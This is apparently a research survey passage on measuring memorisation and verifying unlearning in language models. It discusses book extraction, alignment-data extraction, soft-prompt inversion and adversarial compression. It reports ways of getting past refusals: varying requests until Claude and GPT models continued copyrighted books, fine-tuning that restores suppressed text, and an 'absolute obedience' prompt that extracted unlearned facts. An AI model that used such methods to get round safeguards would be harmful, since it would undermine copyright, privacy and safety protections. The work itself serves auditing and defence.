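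Six tokens from this model's vocabulary carry about 100 bits, or 13 bytes, and the chapter headings add very little. The book has about 77,000 words, so the prompt could not plausibly have supplied its text.

Commercial models are harder to test, because outsiders see only the text they return and filters may block some of it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four models of 2025 a short opening and then repeatedly asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers first had to get past a refusal by trying many variations of the request. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words:

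| Model | Share of the book recovered (%) | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers tuned the settings separately for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they have memorised. The table also shows an unusually successful case. Most of the other attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of *1984*. As a negative control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models, and none of the models could continue even its opening.

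### What a refusal hides

GPT-4.1's 4% is the most instructive figure in the table. The model reproduced text from the first chapter and then refused to continue. The researchers recovered more of the tested books by restarting at the beginning of each chapter and retrying after refusals. The model sometimes refused a request and later fulfilled an identical one. Ahmed and colleagues therefore treat a refusal only as a failure of their procedure to extract more text.

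Refusals can make the measured extraction rate misleading. Suppose a model could continue 60% of the passages in a book but refuses 95% of the requests. Its measured rate is $0.60 \times 0.05 = 3\%$, the same as that of a model that never refuses and has memorised only 3% of the passages. Output filters can have the same effect without any change to the weights. An auditor should at least count refusals, blocked answers and wrong continuations separately, because only a wrong continuation is evidence that the passage is missing, and even that evidence is weak if the model no longer tends to continue texts.

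In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.1 405B before and after the training that made it a chatbot, using the weights Meta published for both stages. They measured how much of each test book the model's outputs covered. The base model's outputs covered as much as 92% of a book, with continuous passages of up to 2,680 words. For the chatbot, coverage fell to between 10.5% and 24.5%. They then fine-tuned the chatbot to expand plot summaries into prose, using only novels by Haruki Murakami, and coverage of other authors' books rose again to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

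The same procedure worked on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, and the longest exact passages it extracted were more than 460 words. The models can't have learned the wording of other writers' books from Murakami's novels. This is the same argument as in the test where pictures of men brought back female anatomy, but it is stronger here because nobody could guess 460 words in the right order.

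The headline figures, which reach 85% to 90% of a book, are much less reliable. Liu and colleagues count any run of five matching words, pool 100 attempts at every excerpt, and include a detailed summary of the excerpt in each prompt. Cooper objects that five words are far too few, and that the summary can supply the words needed for a match even if it doesn't contain the matching phrase. If the summary mentions that Ada takes a lamp and goes down into the cellar, a competent writer may well produce "Ada took the lamp down into the cellar", which counts as memorised if the book contains that sentence.

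Several figures support the objection. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single output contained a match of more than 20 words with its excerpt. GPT-4o fine-tuned on machine-written stories still covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*, although this condition was meant to show that the task alone recovers little. Cooper calls for a proper negative control that runs the whole procedure on books published after the models' training.

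The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* breaks coverage down by passage length. With the Murakami models, passages of more than 50 words account for 5.6% of the covered text. Average coverage was 48.5%, so these passages make up roughly 3% of a typical book. The figure varies widely, and GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in passages of that length. As controls, the paper also compares the test books with unrelated books and with text generated for those books. These controls estimate how often five words match by chance, but they can't measure how much a summary of the same excerpt reveals.

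Liu and colleagues have some evidence against such leakage. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the similarity between summary and excerpt hardly predicted the length of the longest match. The summaries are therefore an unlikely source of the long matches, but this is little evidence either way about the five-word ones. The long passages show that chatbot training had hidden memorised text without removing it, though how much of each book remained is still uncertain.

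### After unlearning

A model retrained without a text is the ideal that unlearning methods are meant to approximate. It should resist extraction of that text because it was never trained on it.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, found a way to extract the deleted text all the same, provided that the attacker also has the old model. They fine-tuned two small language models on a collection of texts, then started again from the original models and fine-tuned them on 90% of the collection. The attacker knows the first half of each deleted text and wants the second. To choose the next token, the attack combines the predictions of the old model $\theta$ and the new model $\theta'$:

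$$\log q = \log p_{\theta'} + w\left(\log p_\theta - \log p_{\theta'}\right)$$

This is the arithmetic of classifier-free guidance. With $w = 1$ the formula gives the old model's predictions, and with a larger $w$ it exaggerates whatever the deleted texts had changed. The attack considers only tokens to which the old model gives a reasonable probability, which keeps the result readable. On one benchmark, the share of deleted texts recovered in full was as follows:

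| Attacker's access | Phi-1.5 (%) | Llama 2 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New model only | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Old model only | 10.1 | 38.4 |
| Both models | 22.4 | 43.8 |

If a person's medical record was in the training data, deleting it and releasing a new model can make the old model easier to exploit, which is alarming for that person. But the last row would be badly misleading as a test of residual knowledge, because the record comes from the old model's weights. The attacker uses the new model only to discount what any similar model would have predicted.

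The first row is more useful to an auditor because it shows the extraction rate after complete deletion. The rate is low but not zero, perhaps because some endings are easy to predict or because the original models' earlier training included some of the texts. If an unlearning method that uses less compute left a rate of 10% on the same test with Llama 2 7B, that would be evidence of residual knowledge, but a rate of 1.3% would not.

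### Extracting the alignment data

Extraction can also recover alignment data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) use this term broadly for examples that teach safe behaviour, instruction-following, mathematics and reasoning. Chatbots use special markers to separate the user's turns from the model's, and developers usually introduce these markers late in training, together with such data. The researchers gave a model only the markers that open a conversation and let it write the rest.

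The researchers worked mainly with OLMo 2 because its developers have published the training data, including 939,000 examples from the first stage of chatbot training. They searched these examples for the closest match to each generated text. When they compared the texts character by character, with a similarity threshold of 0.9, they found almost no memorisation. They then compared the texts' embeddings, with a threshold of 0.95, and found at least ten times as much memorisation by a conservative estimate.

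In one example, OLMo 2 generated an arithmetic problem with the same question and correct answer as a training example, and almost the same working, but most of the wrong multiple-choice answers were different. The character comparison gave a score of 0.70 and the embedding comparison 0.99. Small changes like these, repeated over a long text, push the character score below any reasonable threshold while hardly changing the meaning.

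Barbero and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced some of its training questions word for word. The model was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and does not directly train the model to reproduce the questions. After this training, some questions were about a million times more likely than in the base model.

It is less clear that similarity in meaning demonstrates memorisation. A model that has learned what school algebra problems look like can write new ones, and a close match is easy to find among 939,000 examples. The researchers set the 0.95 threshold by inspecting samples, which shows that the pairs are alike but not that the model needed the training example to write the matching text. A fair control would withhold half of the examples from training and compare the generated texts with both halves. If there were as many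 close matches in the withheld half, the scores would reflect a shared style.

In the arithmetic example, the best evidence of memorisation is a formatting error, which the embedding mostly ignores. The training example had lost the formatting of its exponents, so $12^3 \times 6^4$ appeared as "(12)3 x 64", and the generated text contained the same error in the same place. A model that had only learned to write algebra problems would be unlikely to reproduce it.

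Barbero and colleagues also tested whether the extracted data could replace the original data. They trained a base version of OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples, after some filtering by another model. The resulting model matched or exceeded one trained on the original data on most of eight benchmarks. It scored higher on school mathematics (78.5% against 73.8%), but lower on competition mathematics (17.1% against 20.8%) and following instructions (50.3% against 66.2%). In a similar experiment with reinforcement learning, training on 57,000 extracted problems restored most of the gain on four mathematics benchmarks.

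These results show that the model can pass on its abilities through the extracted data. The data need not be memorised for this to work, since a model that writes entirely new examples can also train a good student model.

For some purposes the distinction doesn't matter. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had models generate safety examples of the kind they had probably been trained on, corrected the unsafe answers, and mixed the examples into later fine-tuning to preserve the models' safety training. After fine-tuning on ordinary tasks alone, an average of 6.28% of Llama 3's answers to test prompts were harmful, compared with 0.58% when the extracted examples made up a tenth of the training data. For OLMo 2, the extracted examples worked about as well as the original safety data (0.50% of answers were harmful, compared with 0.60%), though the corrections may account for some of that.

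### What extraction misses

Most extraction tests look for one exact wording, but models often vary it slightly. Tests also commonly generate text by taking only the most likely token at each step. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby* where this method produces a slightly altered passage, so the test reports a failure. When outputs are sampled instead, the same model produces the exact passage in about one in seven attempts, and one of three close versions in more than one in three. Some other passages had no measurable chance of appearing exactly but more than an 85% chance of appearing with small changes.

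Passages that a model rarely produces are easy to miss. If a passage appears with probability $p$, the chance of not seeing it in $M$ attempts is $(1-p)^M$. Keeping that chance below 5% takes about 300 attempts when $p$ is 1% and about 3,000 when it is 0.1%. Estimating the smaller probability reliably takes around 100,000. The 2026 method instead tracks several likely continuations at once and adds up the probabilities of those close enough to the target. This takes about as much compute as 20 attempts and gives a lower bound on the true probability. For one OLMo model, it raised the share of Wikipedia passages counted as extractable from 1.42% to 2.57%.

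The result also depends on how much of the text the tester supplies. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with openings of 50 tokens, and nearly 80% with openings of 800 tokens. The weights were the same in both tests, so the test with shorter openings missed most of what the model could reproduce.

Better searches can narrow these gaps, but they can't find knowledge that the model hasn't stored word for word. In the main test on *A Game of Thrones*, Ahmed and colleagues extracted nothing from GPT-4.1 that met their standard, although the model's text followed the book's characters and events. The score of zero was correct as a measure of copying but would have been wrong as a measure of how well the model knew the plot. Similarly, a model with hazardous knowledge may be unable to recite a sentence from the chemistry papers that a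 developer wanted it to forget, and still explain the reactions in its own words.

Such a test is even less able to detect skills. For the unauthorised reasoning texts, there may be no passage for the auditor to match, so the auditor would have to compare the model's performance on new problems with that of a retrained reference model.

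## Soft prompts that elicit text a model never saw

Extraction recovers a memorised passage only if the tester guesses a prompt that elicits it. Someone with the model's weights can instead choose the text they want and adjust a soft prompt until the model writes it. A soft prompt is a series of vectors, called soft tokens, that take the place of ordinary tokens. In 2024, researchers used soft prompts to recover text that unlearning was supposed to have removed. A year later, another group used them to elicit the same kind of text from models that had never seen it.

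### Fitting a prompt to an answer

Suppose a developer trains a model on the biography of an invented author, Hina Ameen, and then makes the model unlearn it. An auditor wants to know whether the weights still contain the fact that Ameen's father is an estate agent and her mother a doctor. The auditor gives the model a question $q$ about the parents' professions, adds the soft prompt $s$, and searches for

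$$s^* = \arg\max_s \sum_i \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid E(q),\, s,\, y_{<i}\big)$$

Here $E(q)$ stands for the embeddings of the question, and $y_i$ is the $i$th token of the correct answer. The weights $\theta$ stay frozen. Each gradient step adjusts the numbers in $s$ to make the correct answer a little more probable. After enough steps, the answer becomes the model's most likely output.

Searching for a soft prompt resembles textual inversion but is easier, because the prompt only has to elicit one text that the auditor already has, while a word learned through textual inversion has to produce new pictures.

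Treating a successful search as proof that unlearning failed assumes that the three vectors are too small to contain the answer. They seem tiny compared with a sentence full of facts, and the search changes no weights. If the model then writes out the facts, it is natural to conclude that they were in the weights all along and that unlearning had merely blocked the usual questions.

### The untouched model passes too

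To test the method, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, ran the search on models that had unlearned a text, on models that had learned it, and on models that had never seen it. They used TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They optimised each soft prompt for up to 3,000 steps and, if that failed, doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16. If unlearning had removed something, the unlearned models should have needed more soft tokens than the model trained on the biographies. The averages were as follows:

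| Soft tokens needed | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the biographies | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the biographies | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned by refusal training | 3.40 | 3.33 |
| Unlearned by gradient ascent | 3.34 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned by NPO | 3.11 | 3.12 |
| Four other unlearning methods | 3.06 to 3.23 | 3.11 to 3.24 |

No two models of the same size differed significantly in the average number of soft tokens they needed. The Llama 3 model that had never seen the biographies needed slightly fewer than the one trained on them. When Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 steps, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer, so the averages seem to depend more on the length of the search than on what the models had learned.

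The lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that the models are equally easy to invert. The smallest p-value for any pair was 0.509, for the refusal-trained and the fully trained Llama 2. Together with the published standard deviations, this implies that the test compared only about 50 values per model, so it would probably have missed a real difference of one soft token. But the case against the audit doesn't depend on that test, because the unmodified Llama 2 came out before TOFU existed and about three soft tokens still made it output the biographies. It is therefore a negative control, like the random network in the image tests, but a stricter one because it already writes fluent English.

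Chen and colleagues also tried a well-known version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. It needed between 4.1 and 6.5 soft tokens on average, depending on the prompt's format. Adding two line breaks after the question raised the average from 4.6 to 6.5, a larger change than any unlearning method caused on the biographies.

They then trained a classifier to distinguish soft tokens found on the untouched model from those found on the model trained on the biographies. The classifier learned its training examples, but its results on soft tokens from the unlearned models were inconclusive.

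### How much fits into one vector

A simpler experiment shows that the text comes from the soft prompt. Chen and colleagues generated strings of random characters and searched for soft prompts that would produce them, this time without any question. One soft token was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. (The paper's introduction refers to 150 random tokens, but the researchers counted characters in the experiment.) Some searches needed several restarts, but they found a working soft prompt for all five strings at each length. They stopped at about 400 characters because longer strings would have taken too much computation, so this figure isn't a limit.

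Nobody could have trained the model on these strings, and no knowledge of English helps to predict the next character. The information must therefore have come from the soft prompt, which had ample room for it. Each character was one of 94 symbols, so 150 of them contain

$$150 \times \log_2 94 \approx 983 \text{ bits}$$

An input vector in these models has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, it can hold 65,536 bits, about 67 times as much as the string.

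Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much of this room a search can use. They optimised a single vector to make a frozen model reproduce a long text. They also measured how many bits the vector supplied, by comparing how surprising the text was to the model with the vector and without it:

$$C_H = H_{\text{without}} - H_{\text{with}}$$

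The quantity $H$ is the sum of $-\log_2 p$ over all the tokens of the text. A token that the model expects with a probability of one half costs one bit, and one that it expects with a probability of 1 in 1,000 costs about ten. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Text | Longest text reproduced (tokens) | Information supplied by the vector (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Old books, probably in the training data | 1,568 | 4,866 |
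| Fan fiction published after October 2024 | 1,568 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 4,541 |

The model could not have seen the fan fiction, because the stories were published after the model's release, yet the vector worked as well for them as for the old books. With random words, the vector could hold only half as many tokens, because the model could not predict any of them by itself. The vector supplied nearly the same number of bits in all three cases. An audit that records only whether a soft prompt elicits the text would therefore count all three kinds of text as stored in the model, even the random words.

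Kuratov and colleagues calculate that the vector takes up about 1.25 times as much storage as the text it produces. The search therefore doesn't compress the text, but only converts it into a form that the model can read out.

These figures are slightly too generous, because Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted 99% of its tokens when given the correct preceding ones. In *Progressive Cramming* (July 2026), Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues had the model generate text from such vectors without that help. When the target text was 1,568 tokens long, the model got only about 40% of the tokens right on average, since one early mistake changes everything that follows. They then lengthened the target one token at a time, continuing only while the model reproduced all of it exactly, and found that one vector could still hold 1,438 tokens on average.

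The frozen model contributes the ability to unpack the vector. Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers, repaired the cut with a little training, and repeated the measurement. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B could unpack 97 tokens, two layers 184, four layers 400, and the full 32-layer model 1,438. More layers did not always help, since SmolLM2, a smaller model, unpacked 455 tokens with eight layers but 335 with all 24. Among models cut to the same depth, larger ones usually did better. A larger model may therefore appear to retain more forgotten text in a soft-prompt audit only because it is better at unpacking vectors.

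The model also seems unable to use the text it decodes from a soft prompt. Tarasov and colleagues preceded each question in a multiple-choice test of common sense with a vector that encoded the question's text. The vector should have been redundant, but it reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 62% to 41%, where guessing would give 25%. On a test that required written answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, although a random vector in the same place did little harm. They conclude that the vector steers the model into producing particular tokens without conveying their meaning. Reciting a fact under such steering is therefore poor evidence that the model could use the fact in an answer of its own.

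### Charging the search for what it supplies

Input searches can still be useful for audits, because an auditor can measure how much information the search supplies and attribute only the rest to the weights. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) recommends that researchers set an "injection budget", a fixed limit on the information a test may supply, and publish it with their results.

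The cramming experiments suggest how much information to attribute to a soft prompt. One vector can supply nearly 5,000 bits to Llama 3.1 8B, enough for about 1,500 tokens of ordinary prose. A 40-token biographical answer is far below that limit, so recovering one is no evidence about what the weights contain. Kuratov and colleagues estimate that 128 vectors could hold all of *The Hobbit*, about 120,000 tokens. But if a model wrote out the book from a single vector, most of the text would have to come from its weights. In the extraction experiments, a model produced an entire Harry Potter novel from six ordinary tokens and some chapter headings.

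Ordinary tokens are easier to charge for because each one is a choice from a fixed list. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned this idea into a measure, the adversarial compression ratio. For a model $M$ and a text $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{ACR}(M,y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}, \qquad x^* = \arg\min_x |x| \;\text{ such that }\; M(x) = y$$

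where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the text and $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly, with the model always choosing its most probable next token. They count a training text as memorised if the ratio is above 1, so that the prompt is shorter than the text. For example, a 20-token sentence that needs a prompt of five tokens has a ratio of 4.

The measure also excludes copying from the prompt. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, asked OLMo 2 32B to repeat the openings of Wikipedia articles word for word. It succeeded with 70.1% of the articles in its training data and 70.6% of newer ones. A prompt that contains the whole text plus an instruction to repeat it is longer than the text, so its ratio is below 1 and it doesn't count.

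Nobody can try all possible prompts, so Schwarzschild and colleagues search for a short one that makes the model produce a given text. They start with five random tokens. The search uses the gradient to find promising replacements for each token, tries a batch of single replacements, keeps the best, and repeats this for up to 200 steps. If the model produces the text, the search starts again with one token fewer. If not, it adds five tokens and allows more steps. It stops when it reaches a length that it has already ruled out. On one graphics card, this takes from a few minutes to about ten hours per text for the smaller models.

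On Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, the search found a prompt shorter than the text for 47% of 100 famous quotations. The average ratio of text length to prompt length was 1.17. The search never found a shorter prompt for sentences from news articles published after the model's training. It also found none for random strings of tokens, but that result was almost guaranteed. Each prompt leads to only one output, and with Pythia's vocabulary there are about 50,000 times as many ten-token strings as there are shorter prompts, so almost no random string can have one. The news articles are a better control because a model can partly predict ordinary sentences.

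When Schwarzschild and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the quotations, the average ratio fell to 0.68, which they see as a sign that the measure detects exact wording. But 11% of the paraphrases still counted as memorised, a result that deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Some of these may have been close enough to the originals that having memorised the originals helped the model produce them, and others may be false positives.

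Schwarzschild and colleagues also applied the measure to unlearning. They trained Phi-1.5, another small model, on the TOFU biographies, then used gradient ascent to make it forget 5% of them. After 16 steps, the model could no longer answer any of the forgotten questions exactly. After 20, it described Hina Ameen's parents as an environmental scientist and an architect. Yet prompts shorter than the answers could still elicit a considerable share of the forgotten answers. For the version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter, shorter prompts could elicit almost as many passages as before unlearning. They conclude that the original text was still in the weights.

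A short text prompt gives better evidence of residual knowledge than a soft prompt does. One of the prompts for the Harry Potter model consisted of little more than the words "Harry Potter quoted brave theme", and the model responded with a full sentence of Dumbledore's about choices and abilities. The prompt identifies the subject but contains none of the sentence's wording. For the biographies, the relevant baseline is Phi-1.5 before it learned them, since the same search might find short prompts that elicit some of the answers from that model too.

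### What a short prompt can prove

The ratio can overstate memorization when a text follows a rule. If a user types "count from 1 to 1000", a chatbot may write out all the numbers. Counting each number and each comma as one token, the answer has 1,999 tokens. If the prompt has about eight tokens, the ratio is about 250, far above that of any famous quotation. Schwarzschild and colleagues set this case aside in a footnote because their main concern is copyright in creative works. An auditor of hazardous knowledge can't dismiss it as easily. The numbers do come from the weights, but the model may produce them through a general ability to count, which would survive the removal of every such list from the training data.

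Repetitive text causes a similar problem, since a short prompt can easily elicit the same phrase a hundred times. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest raising the threshold for each text to the ratio that an ordinary compression program achieves on it. With one such program, far fewer texts counted as memorised. This handles repetition but not counting, because ordinary compression programs detect recurring strings but not arithmetic patterns. They also suggest comparing the ratio with the compression achieved by a language model that has certainly never seen the text. Such a model could also predict the numbers from 1 to 1,000 easily, so the threshold would rise for them too.

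The same comparison reveals a weakness in the threshold of 1, even for ordinary sentences. A prompt of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary $V$ can carry up to $n\log_2|V|$ bits. To be sure that the prompt did not supply the whole text, an auditor needs

$$n\log_2|V| < -\log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the reference model gives the text without any help. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so each prompt token can carry 15 bits. A token of ordinary prose costs much less, because a language model can partly predict it. In the experiments of Tarasov and colleagues, 1,438 tokens cost about 4,400 bits, or 3 bits each. By this count, a 23-token sentence needs only about 70 bits, which would fit into five prompt tokens. A short sentence without context probably costs more, but even at twice that rate ten tokens would be enough. The ratio would thus have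 to be somewhere between 2 and 5 before it ruled out that the prompt had supplied everything.

Cooper and colleagues found a case that fits this calculation. They searched for a prompt that would make Llama 2 13B produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made at the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. A 22-token prompt produced the 23-token remark, a ratio of 1.05. For a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which the model may well have memorised, the ratio was 1.21. Both count as memorised by the usual threshold.

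The Brunson prompt succeeded partly because Cooper and colleagues used a looser definition of success. They accepted a prompt if the model gave the target's tokens an average probability of at least 90%, which guarantees only about a one-in-eleven chance of producing the exact sentence. They changed the rule because in 11 of 16 runs, the published code reported a success although the model did not write the target when generating text on its own. The prompt also contains several words from the remark, among them "allowed", "worst" and "scenario". Cooper and colleagues mention a penalty for shared words as one possible fix, but they mainly recommend running the same search on comparable texts from outside the training data and claiming memorisation only for a text that scores higher than almost all of them. With 99 such texts, for example, requiring a higher score than every one of them would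 lead to a false claim for at most 1% of unseen texts of the same kind.

A low ratio is harder to interpret than a high one because the search may have missed a shorter prompt that also works. The length it reports is therefore an upper bound on the shortest prompt, and the reported ratio is a lower bound on the true one. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the gradient-based search with random trial and error, the prompts they found were slightly longer. Unlearning could also lower the reported ratio without removing the text, by making short prompts harder to find.

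A model can also have a low ratio while retaining knowledge of a text. *Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes a method designed to remove only exact wording. It trains a model to avoid the original token at regular intervals, for instance at every sixth token, and to leave its predictions for the other tokens unchanged. On the first five sentences of *Harry Potter*, this pushed the ratio below 1, to about the level of rephrased sentences that the model had never seen, so by this measure the text was gone. But the method is designed to keep the model's knowledge of the story, and it preserves the predictions for five tokens out of six. Someone who supplied every missing sixth token would probably recover much of the original text.

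Searches of this kind would be more convincing if they never used the answer they are meant to find. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran such a test on the Harry Potter model, optimising prompts only to make it respond in the affirmative and using no information about the correct answers. With these prompts, the original Llama 2 answered 57% of questions about the books correctly, and the unlearned version still answered 50% correctly. Some answers may be easy to guess, but the search can't have supplied the others.

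An auditor could optimise one soft prompt on questions about half of the forgotten TOFU authors and then use it to ask about the other half. The biographies are invented, so the facts about one author don't reveal those about another. For comparison, the auditor would train a soft prompt in the same way for a model that had never seen the biographies. If the unlearned model answered the new questions much better than this one, the extra correct answers would have to come from the unlearned model's weights.

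## What a failed inversion can certify

Suppose a soft prompt trained on half of the forgotten authors elicits nothing about the other half, and the developer wants to announce that the biographies are gone. The developer would need a certificate of absence, which is a justified claim that a model cannot produce the target under a stated class of inputs and changes. A failed search can support such a certificate only together with several assumptions that the search does not test.

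### From "not found" to "cannot"

Take an image model from which a developer has erased churches, and an auditor whose 50 attempts to recover one have all failed. To conclude that the model cannot draw churches, the auditor has to assume that

1. the targets represent churches in general;
2. the search would have found a working input if one existed;
3. the detector would have recognised a church;
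4. users have no kinds of input that the test left out;
5. nobody will change the weights.

The targets can be too narrow. If all 50 targets show Gothic fronts, the model may still be able to draw a wooden chapel. The same problem arises with wording in language models. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small language models some invented facts, applied several unlearning methods, and compared the results with a retrained reference. Some of the unlearned models came close to the reference on the phrasings used in training. But when Yang and Yeung rephrased the facts, these models still assigned them a higher probability than facts they had never learned, by 2.82 nats on average, a factor of about 17.

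A search can also fail because it uses the wrong method. In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried seven ways of getting forgotten facts about well-known people out of the same models. They scored each reply by how much of the correct answer it contained, in the right order. Llama 3 scored 0.794 before unlearning and 0.274 after gradient ascent on 30 people. When they masked the person's name and added some example questions, the score fell to 0.014. It rose instead to 0.538 when they blurred the name with noise, recorded how this changed the activations in each layer, and fed the difference back in while the model answered. On a model trained to refuse the same questions, a prompt demanding absolute obedience worked best, scoring 0.805. That prompt scored only 0.157 on the gradient-ascent model, so an auditor who tried only that prompt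 would have thought most of the knowledge was gone.

An auditor can measure how often a search misses by running it on positive controls, which are models known to contain the target and hide it. Suppose the search finds the target in 60% of these models and never finds it in models that lack it. A failure is then 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as likely if the target is absent as if it is present. An auditor who was 50% confident that the target was absent should now be 71% confident. This update depends on the audited model hiding a target in much the same way as the controls do, if it contains one.

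Detectors can also miss content that is present. In the textual-inversion experiments on erased objects, the classifier recognised the requested object in only 77.9% of the original model's pictures. Some of the remaining pictures were probably bad, but the classifier may have missed the object in some good ones. Hazardous instructions are harder to judge than pictures, because somebody has to decide whether the procedure would work.

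An auditor who tries only short English prompts learns little about other languages, long conversations or uploaded pictures. But a certificate that covered every input, including all seeds, would be false for nearly every model, because almost every diffusion model with a deterministic sampler can produce a church from some seed.

### What fifty failures measure

If the auditor draws inputs at random from a stated distribution, failed trials can put an upper limit on how often the concept appears. If 50 independent trials produce no church, the same calculation that limited TINA+'s false positives shows, with 95% confidence, that churches appear in fewer than 5.8% of such trials, since $(1-0.058)^{50} \approx 0.05$. If the detector recognises only 78% of churches, the limit rises to 0.058/0.78, or about 7.4%. Three thousand failures would lower the limit to about 0.1%, and three million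 would lower it to about one in a million.

The limit applies to typical inputs and says nothing about the worst one. Feng and colleagues define a separate risk for each case:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\Pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q(\cdot\mid x)}\left[h(x,y)\right], \qquad R_{\text{rob}} = \sup_{\Pi'\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\Pi'}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q(\cdot\mid x)}\left[h(x,y)\right]$$

Here $Q$ is the model after unlearning, $h$ scores from 0 to 1 whether the target appears in output $y$, $\Pi$ is the ordinary distribution of requests, and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of all distributions that the claim should cover. Fifty random failures limit how large $R$ can be. But a strange prompt that always produces a church might turn up in only one request in a billion. It would hardly affect $R$, but $R_{\text{rob}}$ would be 1 if $\mathcal{Q}$ included a distribution made up entirely of people using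 that prompt on purpose. Once somebody posts the prompt online, it may no longer be rare in the ordinary distribution.

The formula applies differently to an optimised search, because the search's attempts are not a random sample of what users type. If the search fails on 50 randomly chosen pictures of churches, 5.8% is the upper bound on how often that same search would succeed on other pictures from the same source, but a better search might succeed on all of them.

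The trials also have to be independent. One of Yang and Yeung's selection rules chose no model that merely suppressed the facts in 45 cases. The same calculation gives a limit of 6.4%. But the 45 cases came from nine models with five training runs each. If runs of the same model tend to agree, there are effectively only nine trials, and the limit is 28.3%. Yang and Yeung report both figures and avoid the word "never".

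### When somebody changes the weights

All of this concerns a model whose weights stay fixed, which nobody can assume once the weights are public. Dingeto cites several studies in which light fine-tuning, training on harmless text or small edits to the weights brought back much of a forgotten capability. Yang and Yeung add quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer digits. People routinely do this to fit a model on a smaller machine, without intending to recover anything.

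Inspecting a model's hidden states gives some warning of how easily it will relearn what it was trained to forget. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on a few harmless examples and compared the success of this attack with their measure of residual knowledge. The correlations were between 0.60 and 0.71 for the three model families. A standard test of whether a text was in the training data had correlations of only 0.39 to 0.51 with the attack's success. The measure of residual knowledge is useful for deciding which models to examine further, but it leaves much of the variation in relearning unexplained.

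A certificate can cover relearning only up to a stated budget and relative to a retrained reference model. For example, it might guarantee that during 500 steps of fine-tuning on 100 stated examples, the model relearns the target no faster than the reference model learns it.

Routine model updates can also change the result of an audit. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, fine-tuned models on scientific abstracts and retrained them without 200 of the records. They scaled each model's loss on the deleted records so that the original model scored 0 and the retrained one scored 1. An update with 200 unrelated records moved the original model to 0.132, as if it had forgotten a little, and the retrained model to 0.911. A certificate should therefore name the exact model version the auditor tested.

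### A target is not a capability

The auditor has to start an inversion with the output they are looking for. They can do this for a picture of a church or a page of a novel. But a regulator who worries that a model could design a new toxin cannot supply the design, because nobody has discovered it yet. Searching for known toxins would not help much, since a model that cannot recite any of them might still be able to design a new one.

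The difference is easier to see in symbols. Inversion with a known answer $a^*$ looks for an input $u$ such that $G(u) = a^*$. A capability concerns a whole class of problems, and one can measure it as

$$\Pr_{q}\left[V(q,\,G(q)) = 1\right]$$

where $q$ is a randomly chosen problem and $V$ checks whether the model's answer works. A model can score highly here while never producing $a^*$, because it solves the problem another way. It can also produce $a^*$ without being able to solve anything, if the search has packed $a^*$ into the input.

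*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* also notes that a model may combine seemingly harmless pieces of information for a harmful purpose. A developer could therefore remove every targeted document and still leave the capability in place, much as an image model trained without pictures of centaurs can still draw one by combining a man and a horse.

A method from October 2026 solves a smaller problem, that of finding out what a developer tried to erase. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, subtract the original weights $W$ from the edited weights $W'$ to get the change $\Delta W$. The effect of this change on a word with vector $x$ has the squared length

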